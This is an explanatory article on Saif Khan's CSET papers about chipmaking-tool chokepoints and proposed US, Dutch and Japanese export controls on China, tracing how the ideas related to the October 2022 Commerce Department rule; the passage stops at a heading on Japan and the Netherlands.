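# Saif Khan's CSET Research on Chipmaking Equipment and US Export Controls

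## December 2019: the memo on lithography and AI chips

Between 2019 and 2021, Saif M. Khan wrote a series of papers on how China obtains the machines that make advanced computer chips. He was then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. He argued that a few firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold machines that China needed and could not soon copy, so the three governments, acting together, could keep China dependent on imported chips for its most demanding work in artificial intelligence (AI). The United States later adopted similar export controls. Khan went on to hold technology posts at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to his biography at the think tank IFP.

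According to his CSET biography, Khan has two physics degrees from Wayne State University and a law degree from Ohio State, and previously spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer. He practised at Brinks Gilson & Lione and at technology companies including Hewlett-Packard, where he supported software businesses with machine learning portfolios.

CSET was less than a year old when Khan's first memo appeared. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, awarded the center a founding grant of $55 million over five years (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). Muehlhauser (2019) announced the launch on the foundation's behalf on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community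 (Georgetown University, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*). CSET reported that a later agreement raised the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, with Open Philanthropy still the main funder.

Khan's subject was somewhat at odds with the funder's reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and its staff wrote that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Khan's first paper was about how to preserve a technological lead. CSET probably chose the subject itself, since export controls are not among the grant's stated aims and Dewey Murdick, the centre's next director, said that the funding let researchers choose the most important topics.

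### How a fab makes a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on silicon, and a fab (a chip factory) builds the layers one at a time. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), by Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, describes the cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over a wafer, which is a polished disc of silicon. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography tool then shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the resist dissolves where the light has landed. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, polishes the surface flat and starts on the next layer. Process control tools inspect the wafer throughout. The early layers form transistors, and the later ones form the wires that connect them. A chip may have dozens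 of layers. Usually another factory then cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, tests them and seals them in casings.

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* points out that a fab can make trillions of transistors quickly because the tools treat the whole wafer at once. The process takes hundreds of successive steps, and errors compound. If each of 500 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, about 40 per cent of the chips would fail. A country that wants to make its own tools therefore has to match existing toolmakers' reliability as well as their precision. The tools also make up 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*.

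The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres (nm). Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area as the one before. The 7 nm node arrived in 2018 and the 5 nm node in 2020. Smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy. The number is now a label, and no part of a 7 nm chip has to measure 7 nm.

### Immersion, EUV and multipatterning

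Lithography sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be. Engineers estimate the limit with Rayleigh's criterion, which SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* gives as:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k1 is a factor that falls as the rest of the process improves. A toolmaker can print smaller features by shortening the wavelength or widening the aperture. Immersion lithography widens the aperture by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The water acts as a last lens element and raises the aperture to about 1.35. The light is the same 193 nm deep ultraviolet used in older "dry" tools, which comes from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nm as the smallest feature that ArF light can print. That implies a k1 of about 0.27, close to the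 floor of 0.25 that optics sets for a single exposure, so immersion tools had very little left to gain from lowering k1.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shortens the wavelength instead, to 13.5 nm. With the same k1 and the 0.33 aperture of EUV tools, the formula gives about 11 nm. Making the light is the hard part. A generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) explains that air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with nearly flawless mirrors. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only seller, though it makes only about 15 per cent of the machine itself. American national laboratories did much of the early work on the technology, and the chipmaker Intel paid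 for a good deal of it.

A fab without EUV can still get below 38 nm by multipatterning, which splits one dense layer across two or more masks and prints each new set of lines in the gaps left by the last. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* describes chipmakers using immersion tools and double patterning for the most difficult metal layers at 10 nm and 7 nm. According to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, a leading-edge process that uses multipatterning may need up to twice as many exposures, takes longer to develop and leaves less room for error. Small misalignments between the masks also add up. Immersion tools matter so much to Khan's argument because, with multipatterning, they serve every node from 45 nm down to 7 nm, a range that includes most of the AI chips of 2019.

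### The argument of the memo

Khan's (2019) eight-page memo, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, included three pages of endnotes and began with the demand for AI chips. Khan wrote that training a leading AI system such as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could cost tens of millions of dollars even on chips specialised for AI, and orders of magnitude more on other chips. He gave little evidence for this in the memo. Four months later, he and Mann provided the supporting analysis in CSET's *AI Chips*, estimating that using older or general-purpose chips would cost tens to thousands of times as much. They also explained that the argument focused on hardware because AI software, data and algorithms spread too easily for export controls to contain them.

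Fabs typically made leading AI chips at the 16 nm node or below, and no country could do so with domestic suppliers alone. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had used imported machines to reach 14 nm, while the frontier was at 5 nm. Khan and his co-authors later put SMIC's 14 nm output at only 0.2 per cent of world capacity at 16 nm and below.

Khan then found that three countries held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking tools, and that six firms held 78 per cent.

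| Company | Country | Share of world tool market | Share of company revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8% | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8% | 16% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 18% |
| KLA-Tencor | United States | 6.4% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 28% |

Nikon is on that list, despite its 2 per cent, because it was the only firm besides ASML that made immersion tools. Only ASML made EUV tools. Khan called lithography the primary chokepoint, meaning an input that China needed and could get only from a few foreign suppliers. He ranked deposition, etching and process control tools, where American and Japanese firms led, as secondary chokepoints. He took the underlying idea from theories of strategic dependence between states, which he cited in an endnote and developed in later papers.

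Khan predicted that without the advanced foreign tools, China's chipmaking "would eventually become limited to, at best, the 90 nm node". He also thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. He cited central planning that allocated resources badly, a shortage of engineers with the right know-how, the complexity of the machines, and a market so consolidated that a newcomer would need enormous subsidies. He saw know-how as the bottleneck, more than money, blueprints or machines to take apart, because people acquire it only by doing the work.

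The 90 nm figure comes from the best tool that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese firm, was then developing. Khan saw little evidence that the tool was reliable or commercially viable. The controls he discussed in the main text covered only EUV and immersion tools. Dry ArF tools, which ASML and Nikon also sold, work down to 65 nm, so China could have stayed at 65 nm unless the three governments blocked those as well. Khan raised the possibility of a 65 nm threshold in an endnote. The difference hardly matters for AI, since both nodes are far behind 16 nm. The word "eventually" matters more, because Chinese fabs already owned immersion tools and a ban on new sales does not remove them. Khan gave no date for the decline and did not discuss spare parts or servicing, though the life of the installed machines would depend on them.

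### What was new

Governments had controlled chipmaking tools since the Cold War. By 2019, both the US Commerce Control List and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than forty states coordinate their export controls, covered lithography tools for 45 nm and below. Exporters need a licence to ship a listed item, but Khan observed that governments often granted one.

Khan suggested that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly apply "presumptive denial" to applications to export a class of machines to a whole country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides most export license applications. It can judge each on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, under which it refuses unless there is a special reason to approve. It already applied this presumption to some companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign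 parties whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Even under such a presumption, the bureau could still review and approve some exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm on that list, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) noted. Cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands was essential because the United States made neither EUV nor immersion tools. If the Dutch declined, Khan added, Washington and Tokyo could restrict deposition, etching and process control equipment instead.

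All this is in an endnote, where Khan offered it as something a new regime "could" do. The main text does not recommend it. He was much firmer the following April, when Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that if the three states denied access, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs for the foreseeable future.

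Later figures in Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), which returned to the licensing record, support the picture of lax control. According to CSET's summary of the study, American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled from 2014 to 2019, in large part because the controls covered fewer of the tools. Semiliterate's *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* reports from the same study that exporters filed only seven licence applications for such tools in 2018, and the government approved all seven. So few applications from an industry of that size suggest that, for American tools, the short list of controlled items mattered at least as much as lenient licensing. A presumption of denial has no effect on a machine that needs no licence. The figures don't cover Dutch practice, which governed the tools Khan cared about most.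 The Dutch were already holding back EUV machines from China in 2019, so the open question was immersion tools.

### Evidence and admitted costs

The sourcing is thin for a proposal of this size. The firms' market shares and part of the account of the lithography market come from an article on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. The figure of more than 90 per cent comes from a 2016 Commerce Department report, which was three years old by then. CSET calculated revenue from China using shareholder reports, which cover whole companies, so Nikon's 28 per cent includes its other businesses. The claim about know-how rests on CSET's analysis and conversations with experts Khan did not name.

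Later data nonetheless support the market figures. When Khan, Mann and Peterson recalculated market shares with 2019 data, partly from the research firm VLSI Research, American, Japanese and European companies had 96 per cent of the market for tools used inside fabs, and Chinese companies had 1 per cent. ASML and Nikon were still the only makers of immersion tools. They also reported that Chinese fabs were not using SMEE's 90 nm machines for mass production, so the 90 nm ceiling seems to overstate China's capability at the time. SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion tool by 2021 or 2022, which the memo had not mentioned. Khan, Mann and Peterson doubted the plan, noting that going from a prototype to a tool fit for mass production can take years.

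The ten-year forecast has much less support. Khan calls failure in lithography "very likely" in the summary and is just as firm in a section heading, but he is more guarded in the text under that heading. There he calls China "unlikely" to build a competitive toolmaking industry in the foreseeable future and says that a thorough assessment needs further research. He bases the ten-year figure on preliminary analysis, which suggests that China is "likely" to go on relying on foreign chipmaking tools for at least that long. In an endnote he concedes that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire the know-how if it made a concerted effort. In another he lists the research that would test the forecast, which CSET was still doing. It covered the histories of Taiwan's and Japan's chip industries, the literature on how countries develop complex industries, and a measurement of China's access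 to talent and money. The forecast was therefore an informed judgement made before CSET had finished the study meant to support it, and Khan is more confident in the summary than in the notes.

Khan acknowledged that the controls had drawbacks but left weighing them to a future report. Toolmakers would lose revenue, at least in the short run, and the loss would spread beyond lithography, because a fab that cannot print a pattern has no use for the machines that etch it. American firms could therefore lose revenue even though they sold no advanced lithography tools. Some companies might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened after the United States restricted satellite exports. China might also retaliate, though he did not say how.

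Khan discussed the risk that controls would push China to build its own tools, but only for the 90 nm node, where SMEE was already working. That risk was one of his reasons for leaving 90 nm tools uncontrolled. For immersion tools, he relied on the forecast that China would fail to build its own, although a ban would give Chinese fabs the same reason to pay for a domestic supplier.

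## 2020 to early 2021: the method and the proposed controls

The 2019 memo gave a conclusion but little of the analysis behind it. Khan and his colleagues published that analysis over the next fifteen months, first in the 2020 papers on AI chips, Chinese fabs and American export licensing, and then in two companion reports in January 2021. Khan, Mann and Peterson mapped the industry in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, and Khan (2021) used that work to propose export controls in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Another researcher with access to the commercial data CSET used could repeat most of the steps.

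Khan cites two papers on international relations and applies their ideas to AI chips. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a state with authority over the central points of a global network can cut adversaries off from what flows through it. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that a country that relies on a few foreign suppliers risks losing access, and that the risk is greatest when supply and demand barely respond to price and the country needs a continuing flow of the goods. The ideas fit lithography tools less well, because a scanner (the machine that projects the pattern) keeps working for years after delivery.

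### Finding the chokepoints

Khan, Mann and Peterson first divided the supply chain into segments to estimate each country's share. They calculated the value each segment added by subtracting the inputs it bought from its revenue. For fabrication in 2019, they subtracted $66.4 billion for tools and $29.9 billion for wafers and other materials from $248.1 billion, which left $151.8 billion added by the fabs. They then weighted each country's market share in a segment by that segment's share of the total value added. The United States had 39 per cent, its allies in Europe and East Asia 53 per cent and China 6 per cent, nearly all of it from fabs, chip design and packaging. The shares follow company headquarters, so a machine that an American firm builds in Singapore counts as American.

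Chip design software accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the total value, yet nobody can design an advanced chip without it. Because value is a poor guide to leverage, the paper also rates China's ability to make each of several dozen items, from internationally competitive down to none, and counts those rated low or worse as chokepoints for China. The ratings are the authors' own judgement.

In an endnote, Khan gives four tests of how robust a chokepoint is. The item should be tangible and hard to steal or copy. It should be expensive. Making it should depend on tacit (unwritten) know-how, which the memo had already treated as the bottleneck. It should also have few suppliers, preferably because high entry costs and economies of scale keep out newcomers.

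An EUV scanner passes all four tests. Design software does worse, even though American firms had 96 per cent of the market, because customers who install it on their own computers can pirate it. Lin makes a similar point in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using later data from CSET's online map of the industry. Japan had 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, which move wafers around a fab, but the machines are simple enough that several other countries, including China, also make them. Khan gave his tests no cut-offs or weights, so two researchers with the same data would agree about EUV but might well disagree about less extreme cases.

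He then worked out the smallest group of countries that could deny each item to China. A selection:

| Item | Smallest group | Controlled for China by January 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Netherlands | Yes |
| Immersion scanners | Netherlands, Japan | No |
| Machines that coat and develop resist for those scanners | Japan | No |
| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, United Kingdom | No |
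| Advanced ion implanters | United States, Japan, Taiwan | Some types |
| Wafer inspection and measurement tools | United States, Japan | No |
| Resists for EUV and immersion | Japan, United States, South Korea | EUV only |
| Chip design software | United States | No |

The entry for immersion scanners corrects the memo, in which Khan had treated lithography tools for 45 nm and below as items that governments already listed but licensed too freely. By April 2020, Khan and Flynn had noticed that the wording covered all EUV tools but missed the more advanced immersion tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments would therefore have to list these machines before applying a presumption of denial, which is much more to ask of an ally than stricter licensing.

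### Choosing a node threshold

Khan compared four possible thresholds for export controls. A 16 nm threshold, for example, would mean denying China the tools for making chips at 16 nm and below.

| Threshold | Tools that define it | Cost of chips outside it, relative to 5 nm | China's projected 2021 tool spending within it | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Immersion lithography, in most fabs | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
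| 28 nm | Immersion lithography, in all fabs | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | Tools for raised, fin-shaped transistors | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography | Under 2 times | None | Highly effective in the long term, perhaps with too little effect on capacity |

The cost multiples come from Khan and Mann's *AI Chips*. As Khan and Flynn explain, the model holds the number of transistors constant and adds the cost of making the chips to the cost of running them for three years. Older nodes cost more on both counts because they need more silicon and more electricity for the same number of transistors.

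A threshold at 5 nm would cost the toolmakers nothing, because China was not buying those tools, but it would leave China able to make chips nearly as economical as the best. A threshold at 45 nm would impose an enormous penalty on China, but Chinese fabs already owned a lot of the equipment, and Chinese toolmakers were working on replacements.

Khan's preferred controls changed over the course of this work. In April 2020 Khan and Flynn made lithography for 45 nm and below the highest priority. They projected that Chinese firms' share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when weighted by the number of transistors produced. The weighted figures are rough because Khan and Flynn counted a site's entire capacity at the smallest node it made or planned to make.

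The projection also assumes that China would lose every fab at 45 nm and below, as imported machines wore out and foreign companies stopped repairing them. The memo had not addressed servicing. Khan and Flynn cited one precedent, the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, which halted operations after the United States restricted exports to it in 2018 and American and Dutch toolmakers withdrew their support staff. But Jinhua was still bringing its first machines into use, so its failure is weak evidence about fabs with years of experience.

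By January 2021 Khan was more careful. He called the loss of existing fabs a more speculative possibility, said the machines could take years to fall into disrepair, and judged that 28 nm or 16 nm would be "more sustainably effective" than 45 nm.

Careless drafting can also make a threshold ineffective. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Khan pointed out that fabs typically use nearly all such American tools to make 14 nm chips too. The more lenient case-by-case policy therefore applied to almost all of them.

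### The cost to toolmakers

A toolmaker that loses a sale also saves the cost of building the machine. Khan therefore measured the loss as gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of production. For a ban covering every fab in China, the calculation runs:

- $13.2 billion of projected Chinese spending on fab tools in 2021 × a 94% share for American, Japanese and Dutch firms = about $12.5 billion in sales
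- $12.5 billion × a 45% gross margin = about $5.6 billion a year
- $5.6 billion × 2 years = about $11.2 billion

Narrower bans would affect only part of that spending. The loss would be $8.2 billion for a ban at 45 nm and below, $6.3 billion at 28 nm and below, and $920 million at 16 nm and below. Khan called the amounts illustrative.

The two-year figure is the most questionable assumption. Khan reasoned that the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made, so chipmakers elsewhere would build the capacity that China did not, and would buy the same tools. To get two years, he started with the roughly three years it takes to build a new advanced fab. He then subtracted three months for toolmakers' order backlogs, three months for governments' advance notice of the controls, and six months because tools start arriving before a fab is finished.

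That is a reasonable estimate of how long replacement takes if it starts at once and is complete. Khan's own evidence suggests it would not be complete. His calculation leaves out the effect of Chinese subsidies, but he noted elsewhere that they encouraged extra purchases and that Chinese fabs were stockpiling tools. Fabs in Taiwan or Arizona would not replace orders placed only because of subsidies or fear of sanctions. The calculation also holds Chinese spending at its 2021 level, although Khan and Flynn had cited a forecast that 14 nm fabs would double their share of China's fab revenue between 2020 and 2023. Each extra year of losses would add about $3.2 billion at the 28 nm threshold.

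Some errors make the two-year estimate too pessimistic. An existing fab can add new tools in 12 to 15 months, much faster than a company can build a new fab. The total also seems to include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, and Khan wanted to let existing foreign-owned fabs keep buying tools if they obeyed the controls on chips. On balance, two years still looks optimistic, at least for the thresholds at 28 nm and above.

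Khan proposed that governments compensate the companies, partly to win over the allies. A public agency such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, would give each affected firm research funding equal to its lost margin. Money tied to research is worth less to a company than profit, unless it replaces research the company would have paid for anyway. Khan recognized this and noted that the industry was spending about $9.4 billion a year on research into fab tools, so there was existing spending that the public money could replace.

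### Which controls to try first

Khan presented the options more as a sequence of decisions than as a strict ranking. He argued that the United States and its allies should first try to slow the construction of advanced Chinese fabs. If they cannot agree on that, or if it fails, they can try to hold back China's chip designers. If either approach works, China will still depend on foreign chips or designs, and the exporting countries can decide who gets them.

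For fabs, the simplest package covered only lithography, since each type of scanner serves a known range of nodes. If the Dutch refused, the fallback, as in the memo, was American and Japanese controls on other tools. Khan expected less from these controls, because many of the tools serve both old and new nodes and because China's best prospects of catching up were outside lithography. He was not very worried that Chinese firms would buy tools for an old fab and move them to an advanced one, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's staff to install them.

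The widest package covers all of these tools. Khan thought it would help persuade the Dutch and Japanese, since American companies would be giving up sales too. That sacrifice is partly for show, because those companies would lose the sales anyway, as the memo had noted. His better argument is that a ban on lithography alone would let China put billions of dollars a year into that one problem and import everything else, while the wider ban would force it to solve all the problems at once. He did not name a favourite, but the wider package is the safer choice for anyone unsure of the forecast that China would fail at lithography.

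Export controls could also cover materials such as photoresist. Fabs use up photoresist continually, so a ban on it would affect China's existing fabs much sooner than a ban on machines. Khan, Mann and Peterson put Japan's share of the resist market at 90 per cent. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of resists and two other chemical products to South Korea, which Khan said jeopardised Samsung's fabs. Japan lifted the controls on resists that December, and Korean companies were meanwhile finding substitutes for hydrogen fluoride, one of the other two products.

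The last option aimed at fabs concerns design software. The programs rely on a file from each fab, called a process design kit, that models how the fab makes chips. If American software firms stopped accepting these files from advanced Chinese fabs, chip designers could not use those fabs. But Chinese fabs send these files to the United States, and Khan acknowledged that export law might not cover them. He treated controls on software for Chinese chip designers as a fallback, because of piracy and because American software companies would lose revenue.

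Khan insisted that an item be controlled only if China could not make it and all the countries producing it applied the controls together. The Wassenaar Arrangement was too large for this and included Russia, so he wanted a new forum of seven: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. In a short brief making the same case, CSET expected coordination to be difficult and said Taiwan in particular might be reluctant to restrict chips.

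### Who could still buy chips

Khan wanted to keep advanced tools from all Chinese fabs but let most Chinese customers go on buying advanced chips. CSET's summary of the policy paper also puts tools first, followed by targeted controls on chips for uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. Khan's reasons were partly commercial. He estimated that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with roughly $15 billion a year in Chinese subsidies to the industry. A broad ban on chip sales could permanently harm the American chip industry. Khan and Flynn added that if governments restricted chips before tools, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese fabs.

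Targeted controls are hard to enforce because officials have to find the small share of chips going to the military within an enormous civilian trade. The US Defense Department uses less than 1 per cent of the world's chips, and Khan doubted that China's military used much more.

The United States can control chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company began replacing American chips with chips from other suppliers. In 2020 the Commerce Department expanded the rule so that any fab in the world using American tools, software or technical data needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, complied.

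An older rule would probably not have covered these chips. It applies to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent for chips that are not themselves on the control list, and TSMC reportedly put the American content of its 7 nm process at 9 or 10 per cent. The foreign direct product rule has no such minimum. Khan called the action against Huawei effective but wanted governments to use the rule sparingly, because it imposes American law on allies and overuse would give foreign toolmakers a reason to design American parts out of their products, as satellite makers had once done. He also saw the rule as leverage for getting allies to adopt their own controls.

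The policy paper also proposes an AI governance measure, the part of the paper closest to the concerns of CSET's main funder. Khan suggested that the United States and its allies require sellers to report who was buying advanced AI chips, which types and how many, including resales and transfers within countries of concern. The reports would cover graphics processors, reprogrammable chips and custom chips for training AI, but only those powerful enough for data centres. Phone chips and ordinary processors would be exempt. He suggested two possible criteria for deciding which chips to cover, fin-shaped transistors (which most manufacturers adopted at 16 or 14 nm) and a performance level that only data-centre chips reach.

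Governments would then restrict any buyer they found building AI for military use, or building it so unsafely or unethically that rivals might cut corners on safety to keep up. Khan's example was a foreign state running a large AI project to find security flaws to use in cyberattacks. Since such a buyer could rent computing power instead, he also wanted cloud companies to check the identity and plans of very large customers. He left the legal basis for these checks to further research.

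### How China might respond

Khan expected some retaliation, but nothing drastic. China supplied 80 per cent of American rare earth imports, but when it briefly curbed exports in 2010, other countries opened mines, and China's share of world production fell from 97 to 71 per cent by 2018. He rated the danger from gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, as only moderate, because producers elsewhere could expand. In effect, he applied his fourth test to China's own chokepoints and found that nothing kept competitors out. The argument is stronger for mining than for refining, because he acknowledged that China processed virtually all of the world's rare earths.

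He also advised governments to lower the risk by imposing controls only for security and human rights reasons, not purely economic ones. His own plan made that distinction less clear, because one of its two stated aims was to keep chip production in the United States and allied countries, and he suggested offering China looser controls if it ended its subsidies. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen the plan as industrial policy.

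The more serious response would be for China to build its own tools. In March 2021 Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson published *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the study that the ten-year forecast in the memo had been waiting for. Khan had already reported its main finding in January: China would probably need at least a decade to make today's most advanced tools well enough for mass production. In its summary of the study, CSET says that catching up would be exceptionally difficult but "not impossible" for a country with China's resources, and that the outcome depends on five accelerants:

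- **Components.** Toolmakers buy many specialised parts, such as light sources and optics, from other firms.
- **Subsidies.** China would probably spend billions of dollars over five years, more than its small tool industry could absorb efficiently.
- **Explicit knowledge.** Chinese firms can take machines apart or steal designs.
- **Tacit know-how.** About 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned, but those who did often got top jobs.
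- **Collaboration with fabs.** A new tool needs years of testing and feedback from a customer, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to provide it.

Based on the list, the authors wanted the allies to restrict components as well as finished tools, to start with tools that China had not yet acquired and could not take apart, and to coordinate their screening of Chinese investments. They also wanted tighter limits on exports of technical data. But they recommended easing the American rules that require a licence before a foreign employee can see such data, because Chinese engineers driven out of American companies would take their know-how back to China.

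Export controls weaken most of these accelerants but strengthen the last one. A Chinese fab has little reason to spend years helping a domestic toolmaker improve a worse machine unless a ban stops it from buying the best foreign ones. Khan answered that a ban would also leave China with fewer advanced fabs, and so with fewer customers and fewer experienced engineers for its toolmakers to learn from. This argument is more convincing for the most advanced nodes, where China had almost no fabs, than for 28 nm and above, where it had working production lines on which to test new machines.

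## 2021 to 2024: from reports to export rules

On 29 July 2020, while Khan was still working on the proposal, he and Flynn presented it to an advisory committee of the Commerce Department. The department would have to write any new rule. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020), Khan suggested that the United States could also stop companies from repairing machines in China. He insisted that all the supplier countries had to join in, telling the committee that acting without them would be "worse than doing nothing at all".

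*Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (Khan, 2021), delivered on 17 March 2021, was mostly about research, immigration and alliances, and mentioned the tool controls in only half a sentence. Khan also wanted the United States to look for ways to work with China on AI safety. Neither appearance is much evidence of influence, since officials and senators hear from experts with all kinds of views.

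### The National Security Commission on AI

The better-documented route was through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body Congress set up in 2018. In its final report in March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports to China of EUV and immersion lithography tools capable of making chips at 16 nm and below.

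NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the volume on how to carry out the commission's recommendations, cites Khan's January 2021 policy paper twice. One citation is for which nodes each kind of scanner can produce. The other supports a fallback option. If existing controls failed to slow China, Washington could consider further chokepoints, such as atomic layer etching tools, together with Japan and the United Kingdom. Khan had identified the same group of countries for those tools. The commission also drafted an executive order directing the Secretary of State to convene the Dutch and Japanese within 180 days.

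But the commission had reached the main idea before Khan published anything on it. In a November 2019 report, a month before the memo, it observed that about 90 per cent of the toolmaking industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and recommended controlling the tools (quoted in Abdelhady (2020), *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). Jason Matheny was a member of the commission while he ran CSET, so ideas could have passed in either direction, and the citations are not quite an outsider's endorsement.

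The commission wanted firms that sold high-end AI chips to China to certify that the buyers would not use them for human rights abuses, and to send the government quarterly lists of sales. Khan had proposed similar reports two months earlier, but the commission did not cite him on this point, so the origin of its proposal is harder to trace.

### From CSET to the White House

Several of CSET's staff then went into government. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* names four who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House: Matheny, Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan had each written about computing power or chips at CSET in 2020. Chhabra's paper called for the United States and its allies to coordinate their terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. Buchanan warned that time was running out to restrict China's access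 to computing power.

Chhabra joined the government before Khan. By March 2021, CSET described him as a former fellow and the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. He still held the post when he spoke at Brookings' *Global China* (2022) on 30 September 2022, a week before the new export rule came out.

The dates of Khan's own government service are less clear. He was still at CSET when he testified in March 2021. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists him as a visiting professor who was also serving as a director for technology and national security at the NSC. IFP adds that he covered semiconductors, AI and quantum computing there, but neither biography gives dates. By 13 December 2023 he had moved to the Commerce Department as senior advisor to Secretary Gina Raimondo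 for critical and emerging technologies. He later became her counselor and coordinated her AI policy. He also advised the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, but the House created that committee only in January 2023, after the rule.

Khan was therefore very probably at the White House while officials wrote the October 2022 rule. WIRED reports that once there, the four began working with others to put their ideas into practice. None of the published accounts identifies a provision that Khan drafted or a meeting whose outcome he changed.

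### The rule of 7 October 2022

Alan Estevez took over the Commerce Department's export control work in the spring of 2022. Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big, and the rule came out about six months later. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items and that Commerce wanted a more tailored list.

The tool controls depended mainly on where a machine was going. An exporter needed a licence to send any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a fab in China that the exporter knew was making one of three kinds of advanced chip:

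- **Logic chips,** which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with fin-shaped or other non-planar transistors.
- **DRAM,** a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in the chip's densest pattern.
- **NAND flash,** which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more.

This approach avoided the "uniquely required" loophole that Khan had found in the restrictions on SMIC. Under the new rule, a machine that could also make older chips still needed a licence if it was going to an advanced fab. The drawback is that the control depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

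The rule also barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting advanced production at those fabs without a licence, even if no American goods were involved. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that companies had to suspend some activities in China immediately. A toolmaker's engineers install and repair its machines, so the provision did much of what Khan had suggested to the advisory committee in 2020.

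As Lawfare explains, another part of the rule stopped exports of American goods, software and technology for making chipmaking tools in China. That included components, which Hunt, Khan and Peterson had wanted to restrict.

Commerce applied a presumption of denial to license applications for fabs owned by Chinese companies and reviewed those for foreign-owned fabs case by case. Khan had also wanted more lenient treatment for foreign-owned fabs.

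The same rule barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to any customer in China. It used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad, as the Trump administration had done with Huawei. The government had already told the American designers Nvidia and AMD to stop selling such chips to China, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the confusion when this became public on 1 September, five weeks before the full policy.

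### Japan and the Netherlands

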